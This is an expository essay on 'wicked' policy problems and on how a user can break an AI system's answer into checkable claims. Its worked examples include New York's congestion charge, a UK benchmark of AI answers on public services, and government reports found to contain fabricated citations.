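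One result is weak evidence of an adviser's quality. Suppose good advice works in three cities out of four, while poor advice appears to work in half of them because problems sometimes ease on their own. If a council is 50% confident that its advice is good and then sees it work once, its confidence should rise to only 60%. If ten councils follow similar advice from the same system and eight succeed, the figure is about 86%, but the councils would have to pool their results to learn this.

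According to AcaWiki's summary of one of his later essays, *The Experimenting Society*, Campbell complained that economists and other experts of his day extrapolated from past research but seldom used the results of actual decisions to correct it. AI advice will have the same weakness unless councils record what they asked, what the system recommended and what happened next.

A council can also guard against having a failure explained away. An AI system asked why its plan failed can write all of Rittel and Webber's excuses in seconds and make each sound reasonable. So before it acts, the council should ask which outcome should change, by how much, by what date, and compared with which places. If the system answers "10% fewer robberies within a year than in the districts that are still waiting for patrols", the council can check the plan against that. If the system cannot name any result that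 would count against its plan, the council should not expect to learn much from trying it.

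## Which public questions fit the description

Rittel and Webber used street crime as a standard example of a wicked problem, but researchers have since tested whether patrols reduce it and found that they usually do. So at least one of Rittel and Webber's own examples does not fully fit their description. This matters to anyone who asks an AI system a public question, because calling the question wicked suggests that checking the answer is pointless. Scholars use the label freely. The philosophers Arrhenius and Roussos (2025), in *De lömska lömska problemen* ("The wicked, wicked problems"), report about 2,000 articles with the term in their titles and more than 90,000 that use it in the text.

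### All ten properties or only some

Rittel and Webber did not say whether a problem needs all ten properties to count as wicked. Arrhenius and Roussos cite Catrien Termeer and colleagues, who suggest that the ten were originally arguments against an overconfident style of planning, and that later readers turned them into a test. Many authors now use them that way. For example, Martin Wagner assessed plastic pollution against the list in a 2022 article to establish that it is a wicked problem.

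Hardly any problem counts as wicked if it must have all ten properties. The political scientist Guy Peters, quoted by Arrhenius and Roussos, concluded that relatively few of the problems facing governments are wicked in the full sense, although many ordinary ones have some of the properties. His standard was especially strict because, according to Arrhenius and Roussos, he added two more conditions to the ten.

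Policy experts seem to share his view. Peters and Tarpey (2019) surveyed them for *Are wicked problems really so wicked?* and found that they thought few if any policy problems had all the attributes of a wicked problem. In an earlier, more general set of questions in a University of Gothenburg survey, experts rated both environmental and social policy problems at around 4.5 on a scale of wickedness from 1 to 7. They did not consider environmental problems more wicked than social ones, although climate change is the favorite example in writing on wicked problems.

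These surveys measure how experts see problems, and experts could be wrong about some of the properties, since nobody can know in advance whether a policy will have harmful effects in thirty years. Requiring all ten properties also means that a problem can fail the test on whichever one is easiest to remove. Street crime fails because a city can withdraw its patrols, even if residents disagree as much as before about what causes crime and what the police are for. Peters and Tarpey concluded that the full list is not much use for sorting problems, but that knowing which attributes a problem has can help people understand it and design solutions.

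If a problem needs only some of the properties to count as wicked, nearly every problem qualifies. Arrhenius and Roussos think five of them seem to occur in all problems of social policy: the lack of a definitive formulation (1), solutions that are good or bad instead of true or false (3), the lack of a final test (4), the open-ended list of options (6) and the link to other problems (8). They ask why anyone would then need the word "wicked". They had already made this objection in *Wicked Problems: A Discussion Note* (2021). *The wicked, wicked problems*, the Institute for Futures Studies' English summary of their later article, calls the word a "dramatic label".

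*Studying Wicked Problems Forty Years On* (Danken, Dribbisch and Lange, 2016) reviewed 105 journal articles from 1991 to 2014 to see how scholars use the label. The articles mentioned about a hundred examples of wicked problems and 12 of tame ones. Environmental management came up in 41% of the articles, security and defence in 22%, and health in 21%. People who write about wicked problems have little reason to list tame ones, so the imbalance is not evidence that wicked problems are more common.

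The tame examples are more informative, and include timetabling the railways, negotiating wages, building nuclear power plants and enacting a policy to eliminate terrorism. People who live near a proposed nuclear plant might not consider building it a tame problem, and terrorism was among the standard examples of a wicked one. Danken and colleagues suggest that a problem may look tame because people have already settled how to respond to it. Wage negotiations are tame where employers and unions have an established procedure for them, even if they disagree bitterly about the wage. If so, whether a problem is tame can change, because it depends partly on what people have agreed about it.

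Danken and colleagues also looked for a shared meaning of "wicked" in the articles they reviewed. They found that 77% discussed whether such problems can be resolved, 73% discussed the many people and organisations involved, and 57% discussed how hard the problems are to define. They propose these three features as a shorter definition. These counts show what researchers mean by the word, but they don't establish which problems fit it.

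Rittel and Webber's ten properties do not include the involvement of many actors with conflicting interests, though this underlies several of them. Arrhenius and Roussos find it odd that the list omits political conflict, because complex problems differ so much in how hard people fight over them. Their example is eutrophication, in which nutrients such as fertiliser overload lakes and seas, a complex problem but far less politicised than climate change.

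### Whether science is really different

Arrhenius and Roussos also object to Rittel and Webber's contrast between planners and scientists, which they say rests on a superficial picture of science. Natural scientists too face questions with no clear formulation and no clear way to test an answer. One example is equilibrium climate sensitivity, which is how much the planet would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Modellers disagree about how to estimate it, and moral and political decisions depend on their estimates.

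Arrhenius and Roussos raise similar doubts about several of the properties:

- Analysts run out of time or money on trivial problems as well as complex ones, so the missing stopping rule (2) does not single out a special class.
- Endless consequences (4) seem to follow from every human act. Philosophers know this as an objection to consequentialism, the view that the consequences of an act make it right or wrong.
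- Every road is unique (7), but so is every patient, and doctors can still learn from one patient how to treat the next.
- Scientists also rescue their favourite explanations (9) by adding assumptions, which Rittel and Webber thought only planners could get away with.

They add that Rittel and Webber ignored what social scientists can find out, for instance from field experiments.

These objections make it hard to believe that policy questions form a class of their own. They are weaker against the narrower claim that answers become harder to check when a question has one of the properties. A climate modeller with no agreed test for an estimate has the same problem as a planner with no agreed test for a housing plan. Someone who receives an AI system's answer needs to know which checks are missing, not whether the question belongs to science or to policy.

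Property 4, the objection about endless consequences, applies to some policies more than others, even if no policy is entirely free of it. Nobody can trace all the effects of a new bus timetable or a new sea wall. But a council can find out within months whether the timetable fills its buses, and most people will accept that as a fair early test. The sea wall may stand for decades before a storm tests it.

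Newman and Head (2017), in *Wicked tendencies in policy problems*, also challenge the distinction between social and technical problems, but they do so by examining three disputes in which governments had plenty of scientific information: climate change, genetically modified food, and fracking, which releases oil and gas by forcing liquid into rock at high pressure.

The European Union and the United States had access to the same research on genetically modified food, but the European Union required such food to be labeled and the United States at that time did not. Neither simply followed its scientists. The European Union effectively restricted imports from 1999 to 2010, although European scientists had concluded that the products posed no serious risk to health. American regulators disregarded warnings that crops modified to produce pesticides might lead to resistant insects.

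Fracking solved an engineering problem so well that estimates of recoverable natural gas in the United States rose 35% between 2006 and 2009. Opponents feared earthquakes, methane in drinking water and releases of harmful substances. Quebec banned shale gas exploration, at least temporarily, before an industry had developed there.

Newman and Head conclude that all policy problems have wicked tendencies, and that more information alone will not remove them. Their cases support the conclusion about information. If two governments with the same evidence adopt opposite policies, an AI system that supplies more evidence may not help them agree. Head explains in *Forty years of wicked problems literature* that more data cannot settle a difference about values.

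But three famous controversies cannot show that all policy problems have wicked tendencies, because a dispute becomes famous only if evidence has not settled it. These disputes also contain questions that evidence can answer. For example, entomologists can find out whether insects near a modified crop are becoming resistant, although the answer will not determine what should go on a food label.

### Factual questions that science cannot answer

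People may also be unable to get more evidence even when they agree about values. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, used the term "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that people can ask of science but that science cannot answer.

One of Weinberg's examples was whether very small doses of radiation cause mutations. He reported that a direct experiment would need about eight billion mice to establish whether a dose of 150 millirems raises their mutation rate by half a per cent. The number is so large because mutations are rare and the effect is small. Halving the effect quadruples the number of animals needed to detect it.

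Whether the mutation rate rises by that amount is a question of fact that doesn't depend on anyone's values. Scientists can measure the effect of large doses and extrapolate to small ones, but they have to assume how the effect shrinks with the dose, which is what the experiment would have tested.

Predictions about rare events are also hard to check. Suppose engineers say that the sea will overtop a town's new wall once in 200 years on average, while critics say once in 50. If the engineers are right, the chance of 30 years without a flood is (1 − 1/200)^30, or 86%. If the critics are right, it is (1 − 1/50)^30, or 55%. A town that began by thinking both equally likely should be only 61% confident in the engineers after 30 years without a flood.

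Rittel and Webber would have put both cases under property 4, along with policies that show results within a few years. Weinberg's idea is more precise, because he could describe the missing experiment and how large it would have to be. A trans-scientific question may become an ordinary scientific one if someone finds a cheaper method.

Weinberg thought scientists who take part in public disputes should make clear where science ends and trans-science begins. An AI system could do the same when it estimates the risk of a flood or a reactor accident, by stating which part of the estimate rests on measurements and which on extrapolation. Otherwise, its user may assume that a figure such as "once in 200 years" was observed.

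### Degrees and types of wickedness

Many scholars have kept the idea of wicked problems but dropped the sharp distinction between wicked and tame problems. Head recommends a continuum or a typology instead, and *Wicked Problems: Flexible Characterizations and Visual Representations* rejects any fixed set of defining properties in favour of a wider range of possible ones.

In a much-used typology from 1995, the Dutch political scientists Matthijs Hisschemöller and Rob Hoppe sorted problems by how certain the relevant knowledge is and how far people agree on the values at stake. A problem is structured if the knowledge is certain and people agree, and unstructured if neither is true. There are two mixed types in between. Road safety is an example of the first, since nearly everyone wants fewer deaths on the roads but they may not know which measure would prevent the most. Assisted dying is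 closer to the second, since people may know fairly well what a law would do and still disagree about whether to have it.

John Alford and Brian Head proposed a finer division, which the Australia and New Zealand School of Government summarises in *Wicked and less wicked problems* (2021). It has two dimensions. The first is whether decision makers understand both the problem and the solution, only the problem, or neither. The second is whether the people involved share their knowledge and want compatible things, hold separate pieces of the knowledge but broadly agree, or are divided in both knowledge and interests. Together, these give nine types of problem, from tame to wicked.

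Alford and Head also list conditions that make a problem more wicked, such as powerful actors who can overwhelm weaker ones and ways of framing the issue that give some knowledge too much attention. They worry that people who call a problem wicked will treat it as one huge, tangled problem, demand an equally large transformation, and count anything less as failure.

Claudio Lazo, Andrea Kerstens and Angela Greco published a newer typology in *Policy and Society* in June 2026. According to ANZSOG's *Beyond wickedness in policy problems* (2026), it classifies problems by both how complex the system is and how much the people with a stake in it differ. A system is complex if its parts affect each other in ways that are hard to predict, as infections, hospital capacity and public behaviour did during the Covid-19 pandemic.

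The pandemic produced problems of all four types. Delivering food to vulnerable people during a lockdown was a "tame complexity". Allocating hospital resources was a complex analytical problem that called for modelling. Remote work policy was a social dilemma, in which the system was manageable but people disagreed. Protecting the population's mental health involved both a complex system and disagreement, which made it a "complex societal problem".

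| Typology | What makes the problem hard to work out | What divides the people involved | Types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hisschemöller and Hoppe | Uncertain knowledge | Values | 4 |
| Alford and Head | An unclear problem or solution | Scattered knowledge, conflicting interests | 9 |
| Lazo, Kerstens and Greco | Interacting parts and feedback | Values, interests, knowledge and power | 4 |

The two later typologies may be better guides for a government deciding whom to involve. The 1995 version has an advantage for someone who wants to check an answer, because it separates disagreements about values from gaps in knowledge. In the later two, groups can be far apart either because they want different things or because they have read different reports. A good AI system may help when groups have read different reports. It can collect written knowledge scattered across many organisations, and its user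 can then check the collected facts, but this cannot remove a conflict of interests.

None of the typologies settles where a particular problem belongs, because the same heading can cover questions of different types. Allocating hospital resources counts as a problem with little disagreement, which is fair if the question is how to move staff and beds to where patients need them. But people will disagree a great deal if the question is which of two patients gets the last ventilator. Turnbull and Hoppe (2019), in *Problematizing ‘wickedness’*, reject the concept of wicked problems and speak instead of higher and lower levels of "problematicity".

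According to Arrhenius and Roussos, another common way to measure degrees of wickedness is to count properties. The count gives every property the same weight, but some matter much more than others when checking an answer. A question with no complete list of options, several explanations and links to other problems has three of the ten properties, yet people may still be able to test a proposed answer by trying it out. A question that depends entirely on disputed values might have only one property, but no trial would show which answer is right.

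### Super wicked problems

In 2012 Kelly Levin and colleagues called climate change a "super wicked" problem. Arrhenius and Roussos quote the four features that Levin's group added to the original ten: time is running out, those who cause the problem also seek to solve it, the central authority needed to deal with it is weak or missing, and, partly as a result, policies discount the future irrationally. These four appear to be independent of the original ten, and a problem with all fourteen is super wicked.

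Most of the additions describe why governments fail to act. A weak central authority, for example, makes a good plan harder to carry out but not harder to recognise. A shortage of time, however, does make advice harder to check. A city can try one policy against crime for five years and then switch to another, whereas five years of failed climate policy also add five years of emissions. If the people who cause a problem also advise on it, their interest in the outcome is a reason to check their advice independently.

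Discounting means counting a future benefit or loss as smaller than the same one today. A loss of $100 in fifty years counts as about $9 now at a discount rate of 5% a year, and about $61 at 1%. A plan that costs $30 today and prevents that loss is therefore worthwhile only at the lower rate. Two AI systems could agree on every climate forecast and still disagree about the plan because they use different discount rates. A user can easily see the source of the disagreement if the systems state their rates, but probably can't if they don't.

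### Eight questions and the checks they allow

Head (LSE Impact Blog, 2022) says that governments can sometimes settle administrative and technical issues quickly if they have agreed evidence and little conflict about values. The table below starts with a question of this kind and ends with one where people disagree about both the evidence and the values. The middle columns cover the three kinds of check, and the last column gives the numbers, from Rittel and Webber's list, of the properties that most hinder a fuller check. The sorting is a judgement that no survey or experiment has tested, and specialists would dispute parts of it.

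| Question | Fixed procedure | Qualified people, agreed criteria | Acting and looking | What blocks the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this household entitled to a benefit, and how much? | Yes, in most cases | Yes, on appeal | Not needed | Very little; some terms in the rules are open to interpretation (1) |
| How much revenue will a higher top rate of tax raise? | For the arithmetic only | Partly | Partly | No observed comparison (4), differences between places and years (7) |
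| Should schools ban phones? | No | For the quality of the evidence | Yes, for effects that appear soon | Values (3), late effects (4) |
| Which route should a new road take? | No | For cost, safety and journey times | Too late to help | Values (3), one attempt (5) |
| How should a city reduce street crime? | No | For the evidence on each measure | For measures that a city can introduce in stages | Formulation (1), values (3), open list of options (6), rival explanations (9) |
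| How high should a coastal town build its sea wall? | No | For the engineering | Rarely in time | Values (3), no early test (4), one attempt (5) |
| Should the law allow assisted dying? | No | For what happened under laws elsewhere | For some effects | Values (3) |
| Should governments slow the development of the most capable AI systems? | No | For what present systems can do | Hardly | Formulation (1), values (3), no final test (4), one attempt (5), no similar case (7) |

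The answer to the question about the benefit is easy to check because a legislature has already decided the much harder question of who deserves help and how much. Two officials, or two computer programs, can apply its rules to the same household and get the same amount. Some of the rules are less definite, and a tribunal may have to decide, for example, whether two people live together as a couple. But the tribunal has criteria and precedents to work from, and if an AI system gets the amount wrong, somebody can show that it did.

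The tax question has a true answer that depends on how people will behave. Suppose residents report 10 billion of income above the threshold, and the rate on it rises from 40% to 45%. If they change nothing, revenue rises from 4 billion to 4.5 billion. If reported income falls by 5%, because people work less or find ways to avoid the tax, revenue rises to only 0.45 × 9.5 = 4.275 billion, a little over half the expected gain. If reported income falls by 12%, revenue drops to 3.96 billion, less than before the increase.

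Anyone can check these multiplications, but economists disagree about the 5% and the 12%. Results help only partly, because nobody observes what the old rate would have raised. Some economists would give this check a higher rating than it has in the table, since they can compare taxpayers just above the threshold with those just below it. Others would say that the few richest taxpayers matter most and that there is no similar group to compare them with.

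Schools can try a phone ban without much risk. An education authority could introduce it in stages and compare exam results, bullying and absence across schools. Researchers might object that the schools affect each other, for example if pupils who can't use their phones during the day send more messages to friends at other schools in the evening. Teachers and parents might object to the choice of outcomes. Better exam results will not change the mind of a parent who thinks that a child should always be able to call home.

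Arrhenius and Roussos give a reason to question the entry for the road. They write that it is perfectly possible to fix a badly built motorway, and that engineers can learn from earlier ones. They are right about junctions, noise barriers and many other faults. But a route that has cut through a neighbourhood is much harder to fix, so their point applies more to disputes about how to build the road than to disputes about where it goes.

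They would also question whether rival explanations of street crime prevent anyone from checking advice about it. They point out that criminologists today would hardly say that crime has a single cause, or that nobody can find out which combination of causes the evidence supports best. That removes part of the difficulty that Rittel and Webber saw. But a city still has to decide which offences to count as the problem, and ranking the causes of burglary doesn't settle whether to worry more about burglary or about assaults.

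An engineer can check whether a design for the sea wall would hold back a flood of a given height. The question of how often such floods will come is close to trans-scientific, especially if the climate is changing, which makes records of past floods a less reliable guide. Flood scientists would say this is too gloomy, because they can combine records from many coasts instead of waiting for one town to flood. This gives them a much better estimate, as long as the coasts are similar enough. The town must also decide whether to protect everyone or to buy out the owners of the lowest houses and build a shorter wall.

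Assisted dying has only one entry in the last column, though it may be the question on which an AI system's recommendation is hardest to check. Other countries' experience can show how many people choose to die under such a law, what illnesses they have and whether the safeguards work. Some people would change their minds if they learned that relatives often pressure patients, so the question is largely factual for them, but not for those who think that nobody should ever help to end a life or that the decision belongs to the patient alone. Some philosophers would deny that property 3 applies, because they believe that moral questions have true answers. Even if they are right, they have no check that people on the other side would accept.

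The question about AI development combines most of the obstacles. People may be worried about mass unemployment, cyberattacks, the concentration of power or the loss of human control, and a pace that suits one of these concerns may not suit another. A slowdown would affect the whole world at once, so it couldn't be compared with a world where development had continued at full speed. Some of the harms have never happened, so their probability is trans-scientific, much like that of a catastrophic reactor accident.

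Levin and colleagues' additions largely fit this question too. No world authority governs AI, and the companies that build the most capable systems also do much of the research on making them safe. A user who asks one of those systems the question is consulting the product of a company with a stake in the answer.

Some experts would argue that more can be checked here, because researchers already test models for dangerous abilities and the results could trigger a slowdown. A government might promise, for example, to delay any system that passes a certain threshold. Qualified people could then check whether a system had passed it, but they couldn't use the same test to tell whether the threshold was in the right place or whether the slowdown was worth delaying medical and other advances.

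Six of the eight questions, from the phone ban down, involve disputed values, and all six ask what somebody should do. But the question can change once people have agreed on a decision, as Danken and colleagues suggest in explaining tame problems. If a parliament legalises assisted dying and sets out who may ask for it, doctors and courts will have to decide whether a particular patient meets the conditions. An AI system's answer to that question could be checked against the law and the medical records, much like an answer about a benefit, even by someone who had voted against the law.

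## Checking the parts of an answer that can be checked

A law on assisted dying takes a question that people cannot settle and replaces it with smaller ones that doctors and courts can answer. The political scientists Nick Turnbull and Robert Hoppe think that officials handle every public problem in much this way, and that no special class of wicked problems is needed to explain how they do it. Someone who receives an answer from an AI system can similarly break it into claims, check as many as possible, and work out how much of the conclusion depends on the claims they could not check.

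### Why Turnbull and Hoppe reject "wickedness"

In *Problematizing ‘wickedness’*, Turnbull and Hoppe describe policy work as closing and opening sub-questions. Officials close a sub-question when they accept a partial answer and move on, and open one when they ask something that earlier answers had hidden. In a city with traffic jams, they might settle whether the centre is too congested, then ask who drives there and why. This never solves the whole problem, but it can produce enough partial answers to act on.

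In a later paper, *The politicality of problem structuring*, Hoppe and Turnbull reject the idea that wickedness is a set of properties that some problems have. They see a problem as a judgement people make about the gap between how things are and how they ought to be. The same set of troubles can seem intractable one year and routine a few years later, until a surprise or a shift in power makes it seem intractable again. They also object to the word "wicked" because they think social scientists should define their concepts in neutral terms. Rittel and Webber were comparing planning with mathematics and engineering, not writing about famines or mass murder.

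Hoppe and Turnbull also complain that Rittel and Webber overlooked what scholars already knew. They support this with David Braybrooke and Charles Lindblom's argument from 1963 that "the problem" in politics is really a cluster of interlocked problems, whose solutions depend on each other. Two of their other examples are too late to support the complaint, because Herbert Simon's paper on ill-structured problems appeared in 1973, the same year as Rittel and Webber's paper, and Russell Ackoff's work on "messes" appeared in 1974.

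Turnbull and Hoppe propose replacing "wickedness" with "problematicity", which depends mainly on the political distance between the people asking the questions. They argue that it is high only when people stay far apart politically and so cannot reach even partial answers. This fits wage negotiations, but not Alvin Weinberg's question about tiny doses of radiation, which scientists cannot answer no matter how closely they agree.

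A partial answer that lets people act may still be wrong. Hoppe and Turnbull warn that powerful people tend to present a problem as better structured than it is, so a sub-question may be closed because somebody checked the answer or because others gave up asking. Most of the sub-questions in an AI system's answer are already closed when the user first sees it, so the user needs to know which ones somebody has checked.

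### A procedure for an AI system's answer

The user starts by listing the claims in the answer, one to a line, including any that the argument needs but does not state. The next step is to sort them into four kinds, because each kind calls for a different check:

- **Sources and law.** Does the document exist, does it support the claim, and is it still in force?
- **Measured facts.** Who measured what, over which period, and compared with what?
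- **Predictions.** What does the forecast assume, and how did earlier forecasts by the same method turn out?
- **Value judgements.** Whose gains and losses count, and how much? No document can verify the answer, but the user can find out whether a different one would change the conclusion.

Some claims combine facts with judgments and need to be split. Janno Lieber, who chairs New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), called the city's congestion charge a success "by every possible metric", according to Streetsblog NYC's *Congestion Pricing is Cutting Traffic Jams in New York and New Jersey* (2025). A user can check the metrics, but which ones matter and how large a change counts as success are matters of judgment.

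Finally, the user crosses out the claims that failed or that nobody could check, one at a time, and sees whether the conclusion still follows. The recommendation may not need a claim that turned out to be false, yet depend entirely on one that nobody could check.

### New York's congestion charge, claim by claim

Since 5 January 2025, drivers have paid to enter Manhattan at or below 60th Street, unless they stay on certain highways along its edges. Most car drivers pay $9 at peak hours and a quarter of that overnight. The MTA, which runs the subways and buses, collects the money and spends it on public transport. Suppose a user asks an AI system whether New York should keep the charge, and it says yes for these reasons:

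| Claim in the answer | Kind | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| A judge ruled that the federal government cannot cancel the charge | Sources and law | The ruling and any appeal |
| 11% fewer vehicles enter the area | Measured fact | The estimate of traffic without the charge |
| Traffic moves faster | Measured fact | Speeds by place and time of day |
| Air pollution in the zone has fallen by 22% | Measured fact | Later and longer studies |
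| The charge will raise over $500 million a year for transit | Prediction | Earlier forecasts and the first year's accounts |
| The benefits justify what people pay | Value judgement | The weight given to each group |

A federal judge did find the Trump administration's attempt to revoke approval of the toll unlawful, as Nessen (2026) reports in *Trump said congestion pricing would end NYC*. The administration appealed in June 2026, and the appeal was still pending in November, according to Yemi (2026), in *Trump DOJ scrambles for new excuse after judge’s 'breathtaking' rebuke*. Two suburban counties lost a separate case in which they had argued that the toll discriminates against their residents (Law360, *2nd Circ. Rejects Bid To End NYC's Congestion Pricing*). The claim about the ruling is therefore correct for now, but the ruling only addresses whether New York may keep the charge and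 doesn't settle whether it should.

The 11% figure comes from the MTA's *Congestion Relief Zone Tolling First Evaluation Report* (2026) and covers January to October 2025. To estimate how many vehicles would have come without the charge, the MTA started with about 640,000 entries a day, based on counts from October 2022 and October 2023. It then adjusted this number for the season using traffic on bridges and tunnels. In June, for example, it expected 662,400 entries a day and recorded 570,328, or 14% fewer. The counts include vehicles that stayed on the highways and paid nothing, because the older data did not separate them.

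The MTA benefits from the charge, so a cautious user might want evidence that does not depend on its estimate, and the same report contains some. On weekdays, entries rose in only one hour, from 4 to 5 a.m., just before the peak rate begins, and fell far below their old level in the next hour. As in Stockholm, the timing makes other explanations unlikely.

Answering that "traffic is down 11%" would still be careless, because vehicles entering and miles driven are different measures. The MTA estimates that driving within the zone fell by 7.1%, which is the average of two model estimates, 3.7% and 10.5%. Truck entries fell by only about 2%.

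Traffic moves faster, but by how much depends on the location. On the bridges and tunnels into the zone, speeds in the weekday morning rush rose by an average of 23%. At the Holland Tunnel, they went from 10.8 to 16.2 miles per hour, which saves nearly two minutes a mile. On the streets inside the zone and the highways beside it, peak-hour speeds rose by 4.6%. On weekdays in October, they were 8.3 miles per hour, up from 8.1 a year earlier, which saves 11 seconds a mile. An AI system could quote either the Holland Tunnel speeds or the October street speeds, and both would pass a check.

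### A pollution figure that fails

The MTA's *Less Traffic, Better Transit* (5 January 2026), which announced the governor's celebrations, included the line "Pollution Down 22% in the Zone" near the top. A user who followed its link to the MTA's evaluation would have found a contradiction in the summary, which reported no significant change in fine particles or nitrogen oxides around the region.

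The 22% figure came from a Cornell University study of the first six months, and Streetsblog NYC's *How Congestion Pricing Proved the Haters Wrong* (2026) cites it among the charge's achievements. The city's health department later analyzed a full year of data. It compared each place with an expressway in Queens where it expected the charge not to affect traffic, and adjusted for wind, temperature and rain. Its *Air Quality Impacts of Congestion Relief Zone Tolling* (2026) reports no significant difference in pollution in the zone due to the charge.

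The department also gives a reason to doubt any large effect. Vehicles produce about 14% of the city's emissions of fine particles. If a tenth of the traffic disappeared, those emissions would fall by about 1.4%, and even removing every vehicle would not cut them by 22%. The share may be higher in Manhattan, and emissions are not the same as what people breathe, so this does not prove the Cornell researchers wrong, but their 22% figure needs stronger support than half a year of data. The health department's result is consistent with a small improvement that its monitoring data could not distinguish from chance.

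The department concludes that the documented benefits "clearly demonstrate the overall benefit of the program", but its air measurements cannot establish an overall benefit. A user should treat those measurements as evidence and the department's verdict on the whole charge as one more judgement to examine.

### Revenue and the people who pay it

By the end of October 2025, New York's congestion charge had raised $468 million after expenses, or about $47 million a month. Mass Transit's *NYC marks one year of congestion pricing* puts the first year's total at more than $550 million. The MTA had projected $500 million, so it could report that revenue was on target.

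One traffic modeller was less impressed than the MTA. State officials had used his spreadsheet in writing the 2019 law that authorised the charge. He had expected revenue of at least $60 million a month, and in Vital City's *Congestion Pricing, One Year In* he calls the results "humdrum". He had also forecast that speeds in the zone would rise by 4–5%, and they did. The MTA and the modeller can both be right about revenue, because they compared the same amount with different forecasts.

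The claim that revenue will stay above $500 million a year is a prediction, and one good year only partly supports it. The toll is due to rise in 2028 and 2031, but a presentation at the Transportation Research Board raised the concern that politics could interfere with the increases. The federal appeal could stop the revenue altogether.

Some people pay the charge without driving into the zone themselves. Taxi passengers pay 75 cents a trip, and Uber and Lyft passengers pay $1.50. Taxis and other hired cars brought in 22% of the revenue in the first month, according to METRO Magazine. The charge also benefits some people who don't pay it. Early research reported by Streetsblog NYC found that it cut the time drivers in Bergen County, New Jersey, spent in traffic by 14%.

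Low-income drivers get a discount, but a user who looked it up could easily find an outdated figure. Streetsblog NYC's *MTA Will Offer Congestion Pricing Discounts For Low-Income ‘Frequent Drivers’* (2023) describes a plan to take 25% off each trip after the tenth in a month, for households with incomes under $50,000. By the time the charge began, the MTA had raised the discount to 50%. Someone who drives in at peak hours 20 times a month would pay $180 at the full rate, $157.50 under the earlier plan and $135 under the current one. The article was accurate when it appeared, so an answer citing it would pass a check that the source exists and supports the claim, but fail a check that the rule is still in force.

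### The same figures, two verdicts

In January 2025, drivers and passengers paid $48.66 million and the MTA had $37.5 million left after expenses. So of every $100 people paid, about $77 went to transit. If the people who paid also got faster journeys worth $30 to them, they are $70 worse off and transit users are $77 better off. Leaving aside everyone else, the charge produces a net gain of $7.

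Another resident accepts these figures but thinks a loss to the people who pay the charge should count 1.2 times as much as a gain to transit users, because some of those paying work nights or live far from a subway station. The loss then counts as 1.2 × $70 = $84, and the charge has a weighted net loss of $7.

| Weight on those who pay | Their loss | Gain to transit users | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
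| 1.0 | $70 | $77 | Keep the charge |
| 1.2 | $84 | $77 | Drop the charge |

The verdict changes at a weight of 1.1. The two residents can't work out which weight to use by counting traffic, and an AI system that recommends keeping the charge has used a weight even if it doesn't mention one. A third resident might put extra weight on bus riders, who are often poorer than drivers, and support the charge more strongly than either of the other two.

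The $30 is less certain than the $77, because it depends on a money value for each minute saved as well as a speed. If the faster journeys were worth only $10, those who pay would be $90 worse off, and the charge would fail even with equal weights. If they were worth $50, it would pass at any weight below 1.54.

The user can now remove claims to see which ones the recommendation depends on. Without the 22% fall in pollution, the recommendation still holds for anyone who cares mainly about traffic and transit, but not for someone who supported the charge to get cleaner air. Without the court ruling, the charge might be illegal but would be just as desirable. The recommendation can't be made without valuing the time saved and deciding how much weight to give those who pay, and the AI system's answer included no figure for either.

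### How well AI systems handle the checkable parts

The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British research organisation, built CitizenQuery-UK to test how reliably AI models answer people's questions about benefits, taxes, immigration and other public services. It contains more than 22,000 question-and-answer pairs, which the researchers generated from the government's website, gov.uk. They tested 11 models and measured factual accuracy, how often the models declined to answer, and the length of their answers.

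Small and open models could compete with large and closed ones, and the researchers expect all of them to improve. The researchers were more worried about consistency. The models' accuracy varied widely, with a "long tail" of bad answers, so a user who has had several good answers can't assume the next one will be good. The models also seldom responded that they lacked the knowledge to answer.

Their answers were also long, and each additional claim is another chance to be wrong. If every claim in an answer had a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, an answer with 5 claims would be entirely right 77% of the time and one with 20 claims only 36%. But asking for a shorter answer doesn't reliably help, because the models sometimes made more mistakes when the researchers made them give shorter answers. The models drew on material from across the web instead of keeping to official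 guidance. Asking for the official page behind each claim is probably more useful, since the user can then open it.

CitizenQuery-UK suits questions whose answers the government has already settled, such as who can claim a benefit. It would be less useful for questions about New York's air, where the governor's announcement and the agency's report conflicted on the same day.

References are among the easiest parts of an answer to check, yet several governments have paid for reports whose references nobody had checked. In 2025 Deloitte agreed to repay part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to the Australian government on the computer system that penalises welfare recipients. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, had noticed that the report cited works that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. The corrected version disclosed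 that Deloitte had used an OpenAI model.

In the same year, journalists found that a ten-year education plan for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador contained at least 15 citations of sources that did not exist. One was to a film that the National Film Board of Canada never made, and the same citation appears in a university's style guide as a made-up example. Academics suspected that AI had been used, though this was less clear than in the Australian case. Later that year, journalists found false citations in a health staffing plan that Deloitte had written for the province, and the company said it had used AI for a small number of them.

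Anyone could have found these errors by searching for the titles, but it takes longer to work out how they affect the conclusions. The Australian department said that its recommendations had not changed after the corrections. Either the recommendations never depended on the false references, which were therefore unnecessary, or they had lost some of their support and nobody had adjusted them. A reader could find out which by rereading the argument without those references.

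### What the procedure misses

An answer can be bad advice even if every claim in it is correct. In November 2026 the federal government offered $100 million in grants for cities of more than a million people to manage traffic, including by charging drivers to enter a central area, as Nessen reports. Suppose a city with few buses asks an AI system whether to apply. It replies that New York's charge reduced entries by 11%, raised over $550 million and has survived in court, and that federal money is available. Each claim would pass a check. The advice could still be poor, because New York's drivers could switch to the subway and this city has little public transport to replace driving. The TRB presentation lists whether public transport can absorb former drivers among the points other cities should consider.

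The fault lies in an unstated prediction that what worked in New York will work here. A careful user would add it to the list and find it the weakest claim. Unstated steps therefore belong on the list, but finding them takes skill, and two users may fill the same gap differently.

Omissions are harder to catch because there is no claim to check. The AI system's case for New York's charge never mentioned taxi passengers, and checking all six of its claims would not have revealed this. A user can look for omissions by comparing the answer with someone else's list of subjects. The MTA's evaluation, for example, has chapters on traffic, taxis, transit, air quality, revenue and measures to reduce harm to particular neighbourhoods. An answer about the charge that leaves out one of those subjects should at least explain why. The MTA's list also has gaps. For example, it has no chapter on the household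 budgets of the people who pay the charge.

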